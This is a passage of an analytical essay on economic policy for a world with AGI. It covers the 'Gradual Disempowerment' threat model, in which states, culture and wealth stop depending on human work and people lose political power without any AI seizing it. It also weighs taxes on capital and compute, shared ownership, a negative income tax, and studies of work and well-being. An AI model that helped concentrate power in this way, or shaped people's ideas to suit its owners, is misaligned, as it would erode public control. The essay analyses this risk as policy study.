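In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that a state's obedience to its public depends on human work. States rely on soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. A government that fires on crowds risks a mutiny, and its staff may stop working if it ignores an election. Once machines do these jobs, the state can keep functioning even if its ruler ignores the public.

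The argument also covers culture. So far, people have made nearly all songs, news and political ideas, and ideas that badly harmed everyone who held them have tended to lose followers. If AI systems produced most culture and also served as people's friends and advisers, ideas could spread because they held attention or suited the systems' owners. People's loss of influence in one area would then cause losses in another. AI companies with most of the income could pay for lobbying and persuasive media, voters might accept weaker rules, and the companies would grow further. No AI would have to seize power for this to happen, because firms and governments that kept slower human staff would lose to those that replaced them.

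This answers the example of the pensioners, but nobody has yet seen such a mechanism operate on this scale. Societies could also choose to keep people in some of these positions. An economy twenty times richer could easily afford human judges and police commanders who worked more slowly than machines. An army would find it harder to keep human commanders if its rivals' machines made decisions in seconds.

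Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep political power even if production did not need them. They argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy, and that technology may spread that ability widely. In a comment under the essay, a member of the *Gradual Disempowerment* team replies that an engineered virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state run by machines, and that a dangerous population gives the state a reason to control or shrink it. The reply is persuasive because, although Oman's rulers responded to a threat by building hospitals, other rulers have responded to threats by imprisoning people.

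### Inequality when capital replaces labour

Even if democracy lasted, wealth could become extremely concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, so as capital accumulated, wages rose and returns on capital fell. This kept inequality in check, but it would no longer do so if machines could work without people.

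Income and wealth are already unequally distributed in the United States. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, on Trammell and Patel's estimate, over 0.9 for public shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots.

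Differences in returns would then compound. If two equal fortunes grow by 10% and 8% a year, the first will be 2.5 times the size of the second after fifty years and more than six times its size after a hundred. Large investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to small savers, and the share of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would suffer too, because they have been catching up by bringing modern equipment to workers who lacked it, which achieves little once equipment no longer needs workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a global, steeply progressive tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs.

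Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labour share of zero is a special case. It requires either that people and machines be perfect substitutes or that capital grow without limit, and capital will only keep growing if returns stay high enough for people to keep investing. Savers want perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation, and rapid progress speeds up depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value a year. A chip would then have to earn at least 33% of its price each year to attract investors. Capital might therefore stop accumulating while workers still received 20% or 30% of income.

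Albrecht adds that a tax on capital hurts workers as long as labour still matters. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the tax takes half of the return, they will fund only projects that return at least 10%. Firms then buy less equipment, and wages fall.

This is a strong argument against introducing a heavy capital tax too early, but it is much less reassuring about the eventual outcome, because a labour share of 1% would leave incomes almost as unequal as a share of zero. Another possible reply is Imas's argument that human service will stay valuable. But Imas says in Patel's *What remains scarce after AGI?*, a recorded discussion with Trammell, that economists lack the data on consumer demand needed to predict how much people will spend on it.

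### Taxes, ownership, transfers and slower adoption

Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. They judge each policy by its effects on people's welfare, agency and democratic power, by its feasibility, and by how well it would hold up across different scenarios. These standards can conflict. For example, a monthly payment is fairly easy to introduce, but it gives people no control over the machines that fund it.

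Every option needs revenue, and current tax systems depend on taxing work. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that income tax and national insurance bring in almost half of British tax receipts, while corporation tax brings in about 11% and capital gains tax about 4%. A collapse in wages would therefore cut revenue just as more people needed help.

Capital is harder to tax than wages because its owners can invest elsewhere. In Trammell and Patel's example, an investor holds equal capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor can double the holding in the other country in about a decade by putting all new investment there. If it earns 100%, this takes no more than a year. Land cannot move, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so Trammell and Patel think a land tax would raise too little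 to limit inequality. It could still prevent poverty, because 5% of output in the twentyfold economy is $100,000 a person.

A tax on compute would also make machine work more expensive, which would raise the ceiling on wages for the same work. But everything that machines produce would become more expensive too, and data centres might move abroad. OpenAI proposed "taxes related to automated labor" in April 2026, along with higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

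Shared ownership would give people a claim that is harder to cancel than a payment. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control citizens would have:

- With a universal basic income, people receive cash and influence companies only through the politicians they elect.
- With a state wealth fund, the government votes as a shareholder and receives dividends wherever the companies operate.
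- With universal basic capital, citizens hold the shares themselves, so the dividends do not pass through the government.
- With "kill switches", citizens could also shut down machines they owned, much as workers can strike.

OpenAI favours a public wealth fund that pays its returns directly to citizens, but does not say where the fund's money would come from. Individual shares would need limits on resale, or people might sell them cheaply, as many Russians did with their privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. Share ownership also protects people only if courts enforce it against powerful companies, so it does not remove the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

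A Google DeepMind paper also called *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 measures and recommends building on a negative income tax, in which the state guarantees an income and withdraws part of it as earnings rise. With a guarantee of $20,000 and a withdrawal rate of 40%, someone who earns $10,000 receives $16,000 from the state, and payments stop at earnings of $50,000. If wages vanished, everybody without other income would automatically receive the full $20,000. The scheme therefore suits both mild and severe disruption, a good reason to prefer it when nobody knows which will happen. However, the paper's ratings came from an automated system of several agents, so they are weak evidence of what voters would accept.

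Governments could also slow the replacement of workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests giving firms incentives to manage displacement gradually if AI becomes a general substitute for labour. OpenAI proposes trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. Delay would reduce output somewhat, and a country that acts alone may lose investment to its neighbours. But it would give people time to secure ownership and legal rights while employers and governments still needed their work. If Drago is even partly right, those would be much harder to win later.

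### What work gives besides pay

Redistribution would replace wages, but jobs also give people a daily routine, company and a sense of being useful. Kalash warns in *The Abundance Paradox* that a society without work could become alienated and purposeless if its institutions failed to adapt. Studies of people who have stopped working, or could afford to, give some idea of how serious this might be.

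Unemployment makes people unhappier than the lost income can explain. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) followed the same German men over several years and found that lost income accounted for only a small part of the fall in their life satisfaction. Unemployment seems to worsen how people judge their lives more than how they feel from hour to hour. When Andreas Knabe and colleagues (2010) asked Germans about the previous day, the unemployed were less satisfied with life but had enjoyed the day about as much as people with jobs, because they spent more of it on pleasant activities.

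Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they retired, although their days hardly changed. The satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little. Society expects a 55-year-old to work but not a pensioner, so much of the harm of unemployment may come from failing to meet that expectation, and that harm would shrink if nobody expected anyone to work.

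Studies of lottery winners are also reassuring. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, so somebody who won $100,000 earned about $1,000 less a year. A later study by the same group found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade. But most of these winners could keep their jobs, while people in an economy with AGI might not be able to.

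An experiment in Bangladesh separated the effects of work and pay more cleanly. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some Rohingya refugees paid work for several weeks and gave others about the same money without work. The work improved mental well-being substantially, while the money alone did not, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue without pay. The refugees had very little else to do, so the benefit might be smaller in a rich society where people have clubs, studies and families to care for. The experiment also did not test whether people would value a task as much if they knew that a machine could do it better.
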